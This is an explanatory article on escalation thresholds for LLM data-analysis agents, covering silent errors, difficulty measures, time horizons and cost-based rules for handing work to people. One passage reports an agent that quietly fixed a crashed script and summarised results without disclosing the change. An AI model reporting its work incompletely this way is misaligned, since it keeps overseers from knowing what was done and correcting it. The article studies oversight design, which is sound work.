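# When a person should take over from an LLM data-analysis agent: error rates, task difficulty and escalation thresholds

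## What data-analysis agents do, and what it means for a person to take over

A data-analysis agent is a large language model (LLM) that writes code, runs it on data, reads the output and repeats these steps until it reports an answer. Users ask questions in ordinary language and don't need to know how to program. Large companies already rely on such agents. *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one that works across 70,000 datasets at OpenAI and takes questions from staff in engineering, finance and research. Anthropic (2026) reports that its Claude models handle 95% of the company's business analytics queries, with about 95% accuracy overall.

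An agent that is 95% accurate gets one answer in twenty wrong. All of those errors go through if nobody checks, but having an analyst check every answer uses up much of the time the agent saves. Escalation means passing a task or a finished result from the agent to a person. The escalation threshold is the level of difficulty, or of estimated chance of success, at which this happens.

Researchers have often described the division of labour between person and agent by grading whole systems. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) traces how the person moves from doing the work to supervising it and finally to having no role. *Data Agents* (2026) uses six levels modelled on the standard for self-driving cars. At level 3 the agent builds and runs entire analyses under human supervision, and at level 4 it works unsupervised. The decision to escalate has to be made for each task or answer rather than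 for the whole system, because the same agent may add up a column correctly and then get a survival analysis wrong.

### The working loop

Suppose a shop manager asks for the total value of shipped orders in each month. The shop's orders table has one row per order, with an order number, a date and an amount. Its shipments table has one row per parcel, with the number of the order that the parcel belongs to.

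The agent reads the request and determines that it has to produce one total per month. It inspects the files, usually by printing the column names and a few rows, and finds that only the shipments table shows which orders have left the warehouse. It then plans to match the tables on order number, drop the orders without a shipment, and add up the amounts by month. It writes a short program in Python or in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Ordinary software runs the program and returns the output to the model as text. The agent reads the output, revises the program if something looks wrong, and runs it again. Once the output looks right, it reports the totals.

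Real requests can need several rounds of running code and reading the result. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from analysts' work at the payments company Adyen. Most tests prompted the model to reason, call a Python tool and observe the result. One easy question needs at least three execution steps and two data sources, and one hard question needs at least six steps and three sources. Agents commonly went wrong by calculating before reading the documentation that defined the terms.

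### A crash and a wrong total

The shop's agent can fail in obvious ways. Suppose its program tries to read a column called "order_date" when the column is called "date". Python stops and prints an error that includes the missing name. The agent reads the error, corrects the name and runs the program again without a person's help. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's agent makes similar repairs when a bad join or filter returns zero rows.

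Even a crash may stay hidden from the reader of the final report. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 analyse data from a published eye-disease study across 27 runs. One script crashed because it treated visual acuity as categories instead of a number. The agent ran a corrected version and summarised its results without disclosing the change.

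Now suppose the column names are right and the program runs the first time. March had four orders, all shipped, but order 102 went out in two parcels. A join matches rows in one table with rows in another, so order 102 appears twice in the result, once for each parcel.

| Order | Amount | Parcels | Amount the program adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| 102 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| 103 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
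| 104 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| March total | 420 | 5 | 480 |

The program outputs 480, which is 14% too high. This is a silent error, which is a wrong result from code that ran without an error message. The result has one row per month, as the manager wanted, and 480 is a believable figure for this shop.

Database engineers know this kind of mistake well. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) describes a version called the fan trap, in which a report joins revenue per sales channel with units sold per product. If a customer uses two channels and buys three products in one day, the join produces six rows, so each channel's revenue is counted three times and each product's units twice. Tests on small samples tend to miss the error because one channel and one product produce a single row, and the sums are correct.

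The agent's revision step offers little protection against duplicate rows. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *ModularSQL*, twice scored the released answers of one query-writing system to 1,532 benchmark questions, with three different models behind it (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and Gemma-3-27B). Scoring that ignores duplicate rows passed 5.81 to 6.79 percentage points more answers than scoring that counts them. The system's revision stage reacts mainly to syntax errors, missing columns and failed runs, and a surplus row causes none of these. Zhou and Lin's remedy flags a result when at least 80% of its rows are redundant copies, but it would not flag the shop's totals, because the program adds up the duplicates before it prints anything.

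Duplicated rows are one of many sources of silent errors. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent that verifies its work as it goes, scored zero with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In 405 of these failures (69.8%), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. One such run combined two top-five rankings without matching their rows and produced a tidy 25-row table. Silent errors occurred in 38% of all 1,054 tasks.

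The fact that code runs is weak evidence that its answer is right. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write one database query for each of 100 questions, with no chance to revise. 84 queries ran, and 20 gave the right answer. Eleven of those 20 failed a check of the computation itself. For instance, a query that is missing a filter may give the right answer on today's data but be far off on next month's.

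Sound code can also run on faulty data. In a case from *TrustDABench* (2026), the testers planted a second record for one model of range hood in a company ledger, identical to the original except that the quantity was 25 instead of 43. The true total is 1,151 or 1,133, depending on which record is valid. Claude Sonnet 5 counted both records and gave 1,176 as the definite total.

Anthropic admits that none of its safeguards fully catches wrong answers that look plausible and that nobody questions. In *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, Peng and Zhao (2026) of Anthropic's data team explain why readers accept such answers. A dashboard shows trend lines and related figures around each number, but a chat message may contain only one or two numbers, and a reader who rarely sees those data has nothing to compare them with.

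### Questions, review and takeover

The quickest way for a person to help the agent is to answer a question. The shop's manager may have to say whether "March" means the month of the order or the month of dispatch, which takes a minute, plus the time the agent waits for the reply. OpenAI's agent asks for clarification when a request is unclear and, if nobody replies, uses a default date range such as the last seven or 30 days.

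*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents perform when they don't ask about an ambiguous request. The researchers edited 51 prediction tasks so that two columns were equally plausible targets, and gave them to agents with five different models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents chose the wrong column on 39–63% of the tasks, roughly what guessing would give, and never flagged the ambiguity. Asking one short question and getting a truthful answer recovered much of the lost performance. But the agents had trouble judging when to ask. They asked needless questions on clear tasks when prompts encouraged questions, and stayed silent on ambiguous tasks when prompts were stricter. Asking also helps only when the problem is a gap in the request, so nothing the manager could say about March would remove the second row for order 102.

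In a review, a person checks the agent's finished analysis and accepts or corrects it. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, records how long an expert needs to do a task and how long an expert needs to assess a model's attempt. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives these times as 404 and 109 minutes, so review takes 27% as long as doing the task. If the reviewer rejects the attempt and redoes the task from scratch, the total is 513 minutes, which is longer than doing it without the agent. Not all of these tasks are data analyses, and grading time is a proxy for real review time.

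A reviewer can catch only the errors that show up in the evidence they look at. Reading the shop's report would not reveal the error. The reviewer would have to think of counting the rows before and after the join, which would expose it in seconds. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, who felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks. In the eye-disease study, Wu and colleagues traced errors by comparing the results with a published analysis and then reading the code. They call the line-by-line audit a "verification time-tax". An ordinary reviewer would have to do that audit without a published analysis to show where to look.

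A second agent can do some of this checking. At Anthropic, a reviewing agent that challenges the assumptions in each draft answer raised accuracy by 6% on the company's tests, but used 32% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and increased waiting time by 72%. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditors' workpapers, had ten models review and correct completed workpapers. Average scores rose for every model, but some individual workpapers got worse. These checks may reduce how much work reaches a person, but they are not escalation because no person has reviewed the work.

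Takeover means that a person does the analysis instead of the agent, which takes far more working time. *FinancialAuditBench* estimates that auditors would need two to twelve hours for tasks that agents finished in a median of seven to twelve minutes. The estimate for auditors excludes senior review and rework, which the agents' output would also need. Takeover removes the agent's errors, but the person may make errors too. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how the expected cost of errors compares with the cost of human work.

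### Rules before the run and rules after it

Some escalation rules apply before the agent starts, sending a whole class of tasks to a person based on the request alone. The instruction template that Anthropic publishes for its analytics agent has a list headed "escalate, don't guess", which includes claims about root causes and recommendations on pricing. The agent redirects these to the team responsible. Anthropic also uses test scores as an escalation threshold. It keeps each business domain closed to the agent's users until the agent passes a set of test questions from that domain, at first with a score of about 90%.

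The sorting can be less rigid. Peng and Zhao describe an automated routine that watches a channel for data questions and decides whether to answer each new one directly, investigate further or bring in a human. The decision still comes before the analysis, but it depends on a model's judgement of each question, which can also be wrong.

Other rules apply to a finished result and use information from the run. The shop could hold back any total where the join produced more rows than there were orders. Anthropic attaches a note on sources to every answer, so a reader who sees that a number came from a raw table of unknown freshness knows to verify it before passing it on. Dutta and Moharir propose keeping a written record of the intended tables, filters and calculations. Software would compare this record with the query, and a mismatch could block the answer or send it to a person.

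A rule based on the class of task avoids attempts that would fail and is easy to explain, but it treats every task in the class alike, including the many the agent would have got right. A rule based on results can separate good answers from bad ones within a class, but only if they differ in some observable way, and with silent errors there may be very little difference to observe. When a rule applies also doesn't determine what the person then does. For example, Anthropic requires human sign-off on anything bound for its leadership, so the class is fixed in advance, but the person reviews the work at the end.

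### Counting errors over repeated attempts

Setting any such rule requires knowing how often the agent fails. The error rate is the share of attempts that do not end in a right answer. One minus the error rate is pass@1, the average share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, added a stricter measure called pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k attempts.

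Take two agents that each try five tasks five times.

| | Successes on each task, out of 5 | pass@1 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 80% | 0% |

Two agents can have the same 20% error rate and still need different rules for when a person takes over. Suppose agent A always fails one task and gets the others right, while agent B's failures are spread evenly across tasks. If a person takes over the task that agent A fails, all its errors disappear. Agent B could still fail on any task left to it, so somebody has to check its answers. Running the analysis several times and comparing the results would help with agent B, but agent A might give the same wrong answer every time.

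The five attempts can also be used to estimate pass^k for smaller k. *τ-bench* divides the number of ways to pick k successful attempts by the number of ways to pick any k attempts. With four successes in five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. A common shortcut is to raise pass@1 to the power k, which gives 33% for five attempts at 80%. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that this is valid only if the attempts are independent, and often they are not. The shortcut also fails when pass@1 is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty.

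The shortcut can be far off for recent models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business-workflow tasks 20 times each. In results from August 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a pass@1 of 58.31% and a pass^20 of 46.89%, while the shortcut predicts a pass^20 of almost zero. Like agent A, it solves many tasks every time and usually fails the rest. Kimi-K3 is closer to agent B, having solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time.

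The same pattern appears in analytical work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts its multi-stage analysis tasks into three groups by the decision they call for. In the "B-divert" group, 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, got 11.1% of tasks right on all three. In the eye-disease study, six runs from the same prompt, across two modes of use, omitted the same 184 eyes from a group of 5,978 because each script used a strict inequality where the reference analysis did not. A reviewer who took agreement between runs as a sign of correctness would have accepted all six.

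## How the difficulty of an analysis is defined and measured

The difficulty of an analysis is the chance that a particular agent or person gets it wrong. Complexity is a property of the task itself, such as the number of tables it involves, and a complex task may still be easy for a given agent. Setting an escalation threshold requires a measure that ranks tasks by difficulty. Researchers use several, which can rank the same tasks differently.

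### Counting the parts of a task

Researchers still use Wood's 1986 analysis of task complexity, which breaks a task into acts, such as sorting a list, and the information cues needed to perform them. Component complexity rises with the number of distinct acts and cues. Coordinative complexity rises with the number of acts that must wait for others. Dynamic complexity measures how much the acts and their order change during the work. Total complexity is a weighted sum of the three, in which component complexity counts most and dynamic complexity least.

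In *TableAnalyst*, Freimanis and Andersson Rhodin (2024) applied Wood's scheme to an agent that analyses truck test results at Volvo. For component complexity, they gave a correct program one point for each function and one for each data column that the function uses. For coordinative complexity, they took the number of functions minus one, because each function works on the output of the one before. Listing the failed tests for one truck scores 3 for component complexity and 0 for coordinative complexity. Finding the test functions that fail most often in each release candidate scores 15 and 6, which implies seven functions and eight column uses. They left out dynamic complexity because the steps of such an analysis don't change while it runs.

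A weakness of this count is that the same task can score differently depending on its reference solution. For the shop's monthly totals, a program that matches orders with shipments, groups them by month and adds up the amounts has three functions and uses three columns, so it scores 6 and 2. A program that first removes the extra row for order 102 scores 8 and 3, but the person writing the reference solution would include that step only if they noticed that some orders went out in two parcels.

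Anyone can count files, tables and time periods from the request and the data, but counting steps or joins requires at least a sketch of the solution. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27.4% of its 603 data-analysis tasks require more than one input file, and one involves 14. These easy counts can misrepresent difficulty. Twelve monthly files with identical columns need little more code than one, while an agent may fail on two tables that define a customer differently. Only a regression of agents' results on such features can establish which of them predict errors.

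*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier automation research suggesting that complex tasks are less suitable for full automation, and that people find an AI system's errors harder to spot and correct as complexity rises. If this holds for data analysis, human review is less reliable on the tasks where the agent makes more errors, which is a reason for a person to take over those tasks rather than review the agent's work.

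### Labels from benchmark builders

Many benchmarks sort tasks into difficulty tiers. In Adyen's DABstep benchmark, easy tasks generally use one main dataset and little documentation. Hard tasks typically combine several sources and depend on concepts that only the manuals explain. *AIDABench* sets its tiers by the number of reasoning steps an expert needs: up to six for easy, seven to 12 for medium and 13 or more for hard.

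These labels mean little outside their own benchmark. A six-step question can be hard in DABstep but would fall in the easy tier of *AIDABench*, and the two teams may count steps differently. A company that wants to use tiers has to write its own definitions and have somebody apply them to each request.

The number of tasks in a tier can also overstate how much evidence the tier provides. Egg and colleagues made DABstep's 378 hard tasks from 23 core questions by changing details such as the month or the merchant. Each core question therefore has about 16 versions, and an agent that misunderstands one core question can lose around four percentage points on the hard tasks. Egg and colleagues also found a correlation of only 49% between models' scores on easy and hard tasks, so a good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will do on hard ones.

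### The share of agents that fail

A more direct method is to have several agents attempt a task and count how many fail. This count depends on which agents are tested, and it falls as better models replace them. A task with a wrong reference answer will also look extremely hard, because every correct attempt counts as a failure.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, separates the difficulty of the task from the ability of the agent. Its usual formula is:

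P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The slope a determines how fast that chance changes with the difference θ − b. With a slope of 1, an agent whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and reaching 95% takes a difference of about three units. With a slope of 2, it takes about 1.5 units.

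The usefulness of an escalation threshold depends heavily on the slope. If the slope is steep, agents go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing within a narrow band of difficulty, and a threshold just below that band removes most errors while adding little human work. If it is almost flat, agents fail at similar rates on easy and hard tasks, and no threshold on this scale will separate good answers from bad ones.

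Researchers estimate these values by collecting graded attempts by many agents at many tasks and finding the numbers that best fit the pattern of successes. A new task has no value for b until agents have attempted it and somebody has graded their answers. The formula also puts all tasks on a single scale, so it can't represent one agent being better at joins and another being better at statistics.

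### The time a skilled person needs

Human working time offers a way to give a task a difficulty before any agent has attempted it. Let t be the time a skilled person needs, and t50 the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Putting log t in place of b, log t50 in place of θ and β in place of a turns the item response formula into:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/t50)^β)

The value t50 is the agent's 50% time horizon. It describes how difficult the tasks are, measured by how long they take a person, not how long the agent runs.

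Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1. A task that takes a person one hour has a t/t50 of 0.25, so the agent's chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. For a 95% chance, t/t50 can be at most 1/0.95 − 1, or about 0.053, so the task can take a person no more than about 13 minutes. The table gives the longest task, in human time, that meets each required success rate, for this slope and two others.

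| Required chance of success | β = 0.6 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 27 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 13 minutes | 55 minutes |

If a manager gave this agent every task of up to four hours, it would fail half of the longest ones. A 50% horizon is useful for comparing models, but it works as an escalation threshold only if that failure rate is acceptable.

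The evaluation nonprofit METR obtains the times by paying professionals to do most of the tasks under the same conditions as the agents, according to its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The professionals work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then fits the curve above to each model's results.

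As time horizons have grown longer, estimates of them have become imprecise. METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that there are few tasks of the longest lengths and their completion times are often estimated rather than measured. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

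METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. He adds that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. At that pace, an escalation threshold set in human working time would be out of date within months.

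Time horizons at high success rates are much harder to estimate than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR's curve gives an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. This implies a slope of about 0.6 and, if the curve holds that far, a 95% horizon of around five minutes. The slope is shallow partly because the model sometimes fails very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, but the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Extending the new curve to 95% gives a horizon of more than 20 minutes, about four times the original figure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

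The human completion times add further error. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an escalation threshold depends on the length of the horizon, which a stable doubling time does not establish.

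METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other domains, METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons, but the horizons differed in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A horizon measured on programming tasks therefore can't be used to set an escalation threshold for a different kind of work, such as survival analysis.

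METR's tasks are tidier than most office work, with complete instructions and answers that software can check. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when graders judge all of the work rather than only what software can test. METR likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer, so an analyst who already knows the company's data may need much less time for the same question.

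Data from real work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticizes such forecasts, and his comparison relies on METR horizons estimated from a separate index of model capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

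### Why people and machines find different tasks hard

Human time predicts an agent's success only if the tasks that take people longer are also harder for the agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. He estimated the shape of the relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI from the data, rather than assuming a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On these software tasks, a rule that gave two-minute jobs to agents and 30-minute jobs to people would therefore hardly separate easy tasks from hard ones. By contrast, the standard formula, with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1, would predict success rates of 99% on two-minute tasks and 89% on 30-minute tasks.

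Tasks that take people the same time can also differ in how hard they are for an agent. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Like agent A, it had a fixed outcome on most tasks. Human time doesn't distinguish these groups, so a threshold at two hours would send people many tasks that GPT-5 always solves and leave it with some that it always fails.

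The time a person takes on a task reflects effort as well as difficulty. METR notes that agents often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things than people do. An analyst might spend a day renaming 500 columns by hand, which is slow but not hard, and an agent would finish in minutes. METR tries to exclude plain repetition from its measure by treating 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

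People also have knowledge that the agent lacks. Someone who packs the shop's orders knows that large ones go out in two parcels, and would question the March total within seconds. An agent that has only the two tables may never find the problem.

Training can widen the gap between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for a model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The method works well where software can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In data analysis,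 calculating last month's refunds has a checkable answer, while finding out why refunds rose requires judgement about which explanations to investigate, even though it might take a person no longer.

### Ambiguity and traps in the data

None of these measures shows whether the request has more than one reasonable meaning. The analysis needs the same tables and about the same working time whichever meaning of "March" the shop's manager has in mind. One way to measure ambiguity is to ask several analysts separately what they would calculate and count how often their answers differ. This takes little time because nobody has to run the analysis, but analysts from the same team may share an assumption that the manager doesn't.

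Researchers can also measure how much difficulty an ambiguity or a data trap adds by editing a task to include one. Stoisser and colleagues created an ambiguity with two plausible target columns, and *TrustDABench* created a data trap with a duplicate ledger record. Because the rest of the task stays the same, any drop in success comes from the edit. These tests don't measure how often a company's own requests are ambiguous or its tables contain duplicates, so the results don't convert directly into an error rate for its work.

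Undocumented knowledge causes a related problem. Irons and colleagues cite a recommendation to keep people involved in tasks that depend on it, while AI collects and combines the information. A data team can ask whether a new colleague could answer the request from the documentation alone, because if not, the agent probably can't either.

Traps in the data are easier to find in advance, since a simple query can detect some of them. For the shop, a query for orders with more than one row in the shipments table would reveal order 102 before the agent wrote any code. But somebody has to think of the right check, and no list of checks will cover a column that changed from euros to dollars halfway through the year without a note.

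### What is known before the agent starts

Only a difficulty measure available before the run can be used to assign a task to a person in advance. The other measures can still be used to describe similar past tasks or to trigger a review after the run.

| Measure | What a new task needs | Known before the run? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty label | A written definition and somebody to apply it | Yes |
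| Files, tables, time periods | A look at the request and the data | Yes |
| Steps and joins | A correct solution | Only as an estimate |
| Human working time | Timed attempts by skilled people | Only as an estimate |
| Share of agents that fail | Graded attempts by several agents | Only from similar past tasks |
| Ambiguity | Separate readings by people who know the business | Yes, if somebody asks them |
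| Traps in the data | Checks on the tables | Only those the checks cover |

An estimate of working time can be far off. In METR's data, 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If an analyst expects a task to take 13 minutes, the agent from the earlier example, with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1, should have a 95% chance of success. If the task really takes four times as long, the agent's chance of success is about 83%, and its error rate is more than three times what the threshold was meant to allow.

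Software can also score the wording of a request. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *EFFGEN*, built a framework for small language models that gives each request a complexity score from 0 to 10 before the agent starts. The score is a weighted average of five parts:

- the number of words (15%)
- the number of separate requirements, counted from questions, conjunctions, numbered items and semicolons (25%)
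- the number of knowledge domains that the keywords suggest (20%)
- the kinds of tools needed (20%)
- the depth of reasoning, from 3 for words like "list" or "show" up to 9 for words like "design" (20%)

The system sends requests that score below a threshold to a single agent and splits the others into subtasks. Srivastava and colleagues report that this routing reduced computation wasted on wrongly assigned tasks by 23%, and that it helped larger models more than smaller ones. The system uses the score to choose how to run agents, so these results don't show that the score could be used to decide when a person should take over. If the shop's manager types "Show the total value of shipped orders for each month", the request gets the lowest possible marks for length and depth of reasoning, and its wording gives no sign of the second parcel.

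A language model could rate the request instead, as one does in Anthropic's routine for sorting incoming questions. Freimanis and Andersson Rhodin tested such ratings on 50 queries about truck tests. They had a model rate whether each query was complex and estimate how many operations it would need. They then compared these ratings with whether the agent failed to produce a usable table. The correlation was 0.04 for the complexity rating and zero for the number of operations. With only 50 queries, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.3. The agent dates from 2024, and current models may rate requests better.

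Eight of the 20 measures in the same test had a statistically significant correlation with failure. All eight came from the agent's plans, and most reflected how much the agent changed its first plan. For instance, longer revised plans were associated with more failures (a correlation of 0.47). These signals appear only after the agent has begun, so they could help decide when to stop a run but not who should be given the task. Among the runs that produced a usable table, none of the 20 measures correlated significantly with how close the table was to the right answer.

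## The theory of the threshold: weighing errors against human work

Whether a person should take over an analysis from an agent depends on the agent's chance of getting it right, what a mistake would cost and what the person's time costs. An 88% chance of success is therefore not enough to decide by itself. The simplest theory of the escalation threshold compares the two costs for each task.

### The basic rule

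Let p be the chance that the agent's answer is right, c_l the cost of having a person do the work, and c_w the cost of an error that nobody catches. Both costs can be in money or in hours, as long as they use the same unit. A company that accepts the agent's answer pays c_w with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c_w. If a person takes over and makes no mistakes, the cost is c_l. Escalation is cheaper when:

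c_l < (1 − p)c_w

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives the rule. Escalate when:

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an uncaught error costs twice as much as the person's work, the cut-off is 50%. If it costs 100 times as much, the cut-off is 99%. If an error costs less than the work, the cut-off is below zero and the agent keeps every task.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 97% of easy tasks, 88% of medium tasks and 60% of hard tasks. With c_l = 1 and c_w = 10, the cut-off is 90%.

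| Tier | Agent's success rate | Expected cost of accepting the answer | Cost of takeover | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 0.3 | 1 | Agent |
| Medium | 88% | 1.2 | 1 | Person |
| Hard | 60% | 4.0 | 1 | Person |

Medium-tier tasks go to a person even though the agent gets nearly nine in ten of them right. If the three tiers are equally common, following the rule costs an average of 0.77 per task, compared with 1 if people do every task and 1.83 if the agent does.

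A manager who can't estimate c_w can instead calculate the break-even error cost, c_l/(1 − p), above which takeover is worthwhile. This is 33 times the cost of the person's work for the easy tier, 8.3 times for the medium tier and 2.5 times for the hard tier. *Counting the Bandages* calculates a similar break-even cost for whole workflows. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

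### The reject option

Engineers studied this decision long before LLMs existed, for machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) considers a machine that can reject a character blurred by worn printing or electrical noise instead of guessing. Chow's best system minimises the expected penalty, given a penalty set in advance for each outcome. An alternative version makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate.

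Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. In the framework that grew out of this work, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, which corresponds to c_l/c_w. The machine should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above 1 − c, a condition called Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't require an exact probability. If c is 0.2, the machine should answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%, because both are above 80%.

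In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the same reasoning to LLM agents and prove two theorems. The first is that if an agent's estimates of its own chance of success are perfectly calibrated, 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. With a lower threshold, the agent would keep some tasks whose expected error cost is more than c_l, and with a higher one, it would hand people some tasks whose expected error cost is less than c_l.

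The threshold is unique only if some tasks have success rates just above and just below it. With the three tiers above, any threshold above 88% and up to 97% leads to the same decisions, so a company with these tiers doesn't need to know whether an error costs 10 or 30 times as much as a person's work.

### What a wrong estimate costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem covers an agent that uses the right threshold but misjudges its own chance of success by a constant amount. If the agent overestimates by five percentage points, a 90% threshold works like an 85% one. Under the theorem, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident.

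Each misplaced task adds a cost equal to c_w times the distance between its true success rate and the cut-off. Accepting an answer with an 89% chance of being right raises the cost from 1 to 1.1, while accepting one with a 70% chance raises it from 1 to 3. A larger bias therefore misplaces more tasks, and the additional ones add more cost because they are farther from the cut-off.

If tasks' true success rates range evenly from 50% to 100%, the correct 90% threshold gives an average cost of 0.90 per task. A bias of five points in either direction raises it to 0.925, and a bias of ten points raises it to 1. At 20 points, overconfidence raises it to 1.30, while underconfidence leaves it at 1 because people already do every task once the bias reaches ten points.

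A company can correct a constant bias if it knows how large the bias is. If an agent is always five points overconfident, the company can require a stated confidence of 95% instead of 90%. But in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments the bias varied by model and domain, so one correction may not work everywhere. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand a task to a stronger one, and proves that poor calibration limits how well any rule for handing over tasks can work, with confidently wrong answers doing the most damage.

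### When the person also makes mistakes

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejected case, however well the person handles it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed "learning to defer", in which a model also learns which cases the person handles well or badly. They prove that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every case. Their example is a model that is bad at detecting non-pigmented melanoma. The model should normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting this cancer, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

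Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when only errors count, and not the expert's time, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also allow for a penalty each time the expert is used. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as α times the expert's error plus a fixed amount β, so that an expert's mistakes can be weighted separately.

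For data analysis, let h be the chance that the person gets the task wrong, and suppose that a person's error costs as much as an agent's. Takeover then costs c_l + h·c_w, and it is the cheaper choice when:

p < 1 − h − c_l/c_w

In the example, if the person makes errors on 5% of tasks, the cut-off falls from 90% to 85%. Takeover now costs 1.5 per task, while accepting the agent's answers in the medium tier still costs 1.2, so the agent handles that tier. The person is more accurate than the agent (95% against 88%), but over 100 tasks this avoids only seven errors, which saves 70, while the person's work costs 100.

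The decision for the medium tier changes when h reaches 2%. A company that doesn't know whether its analysts get 1% or 3% of such tasks wrong can't tell whether the analysts or the agent should do them, and it would have to audit hundreds of analyses to find out.

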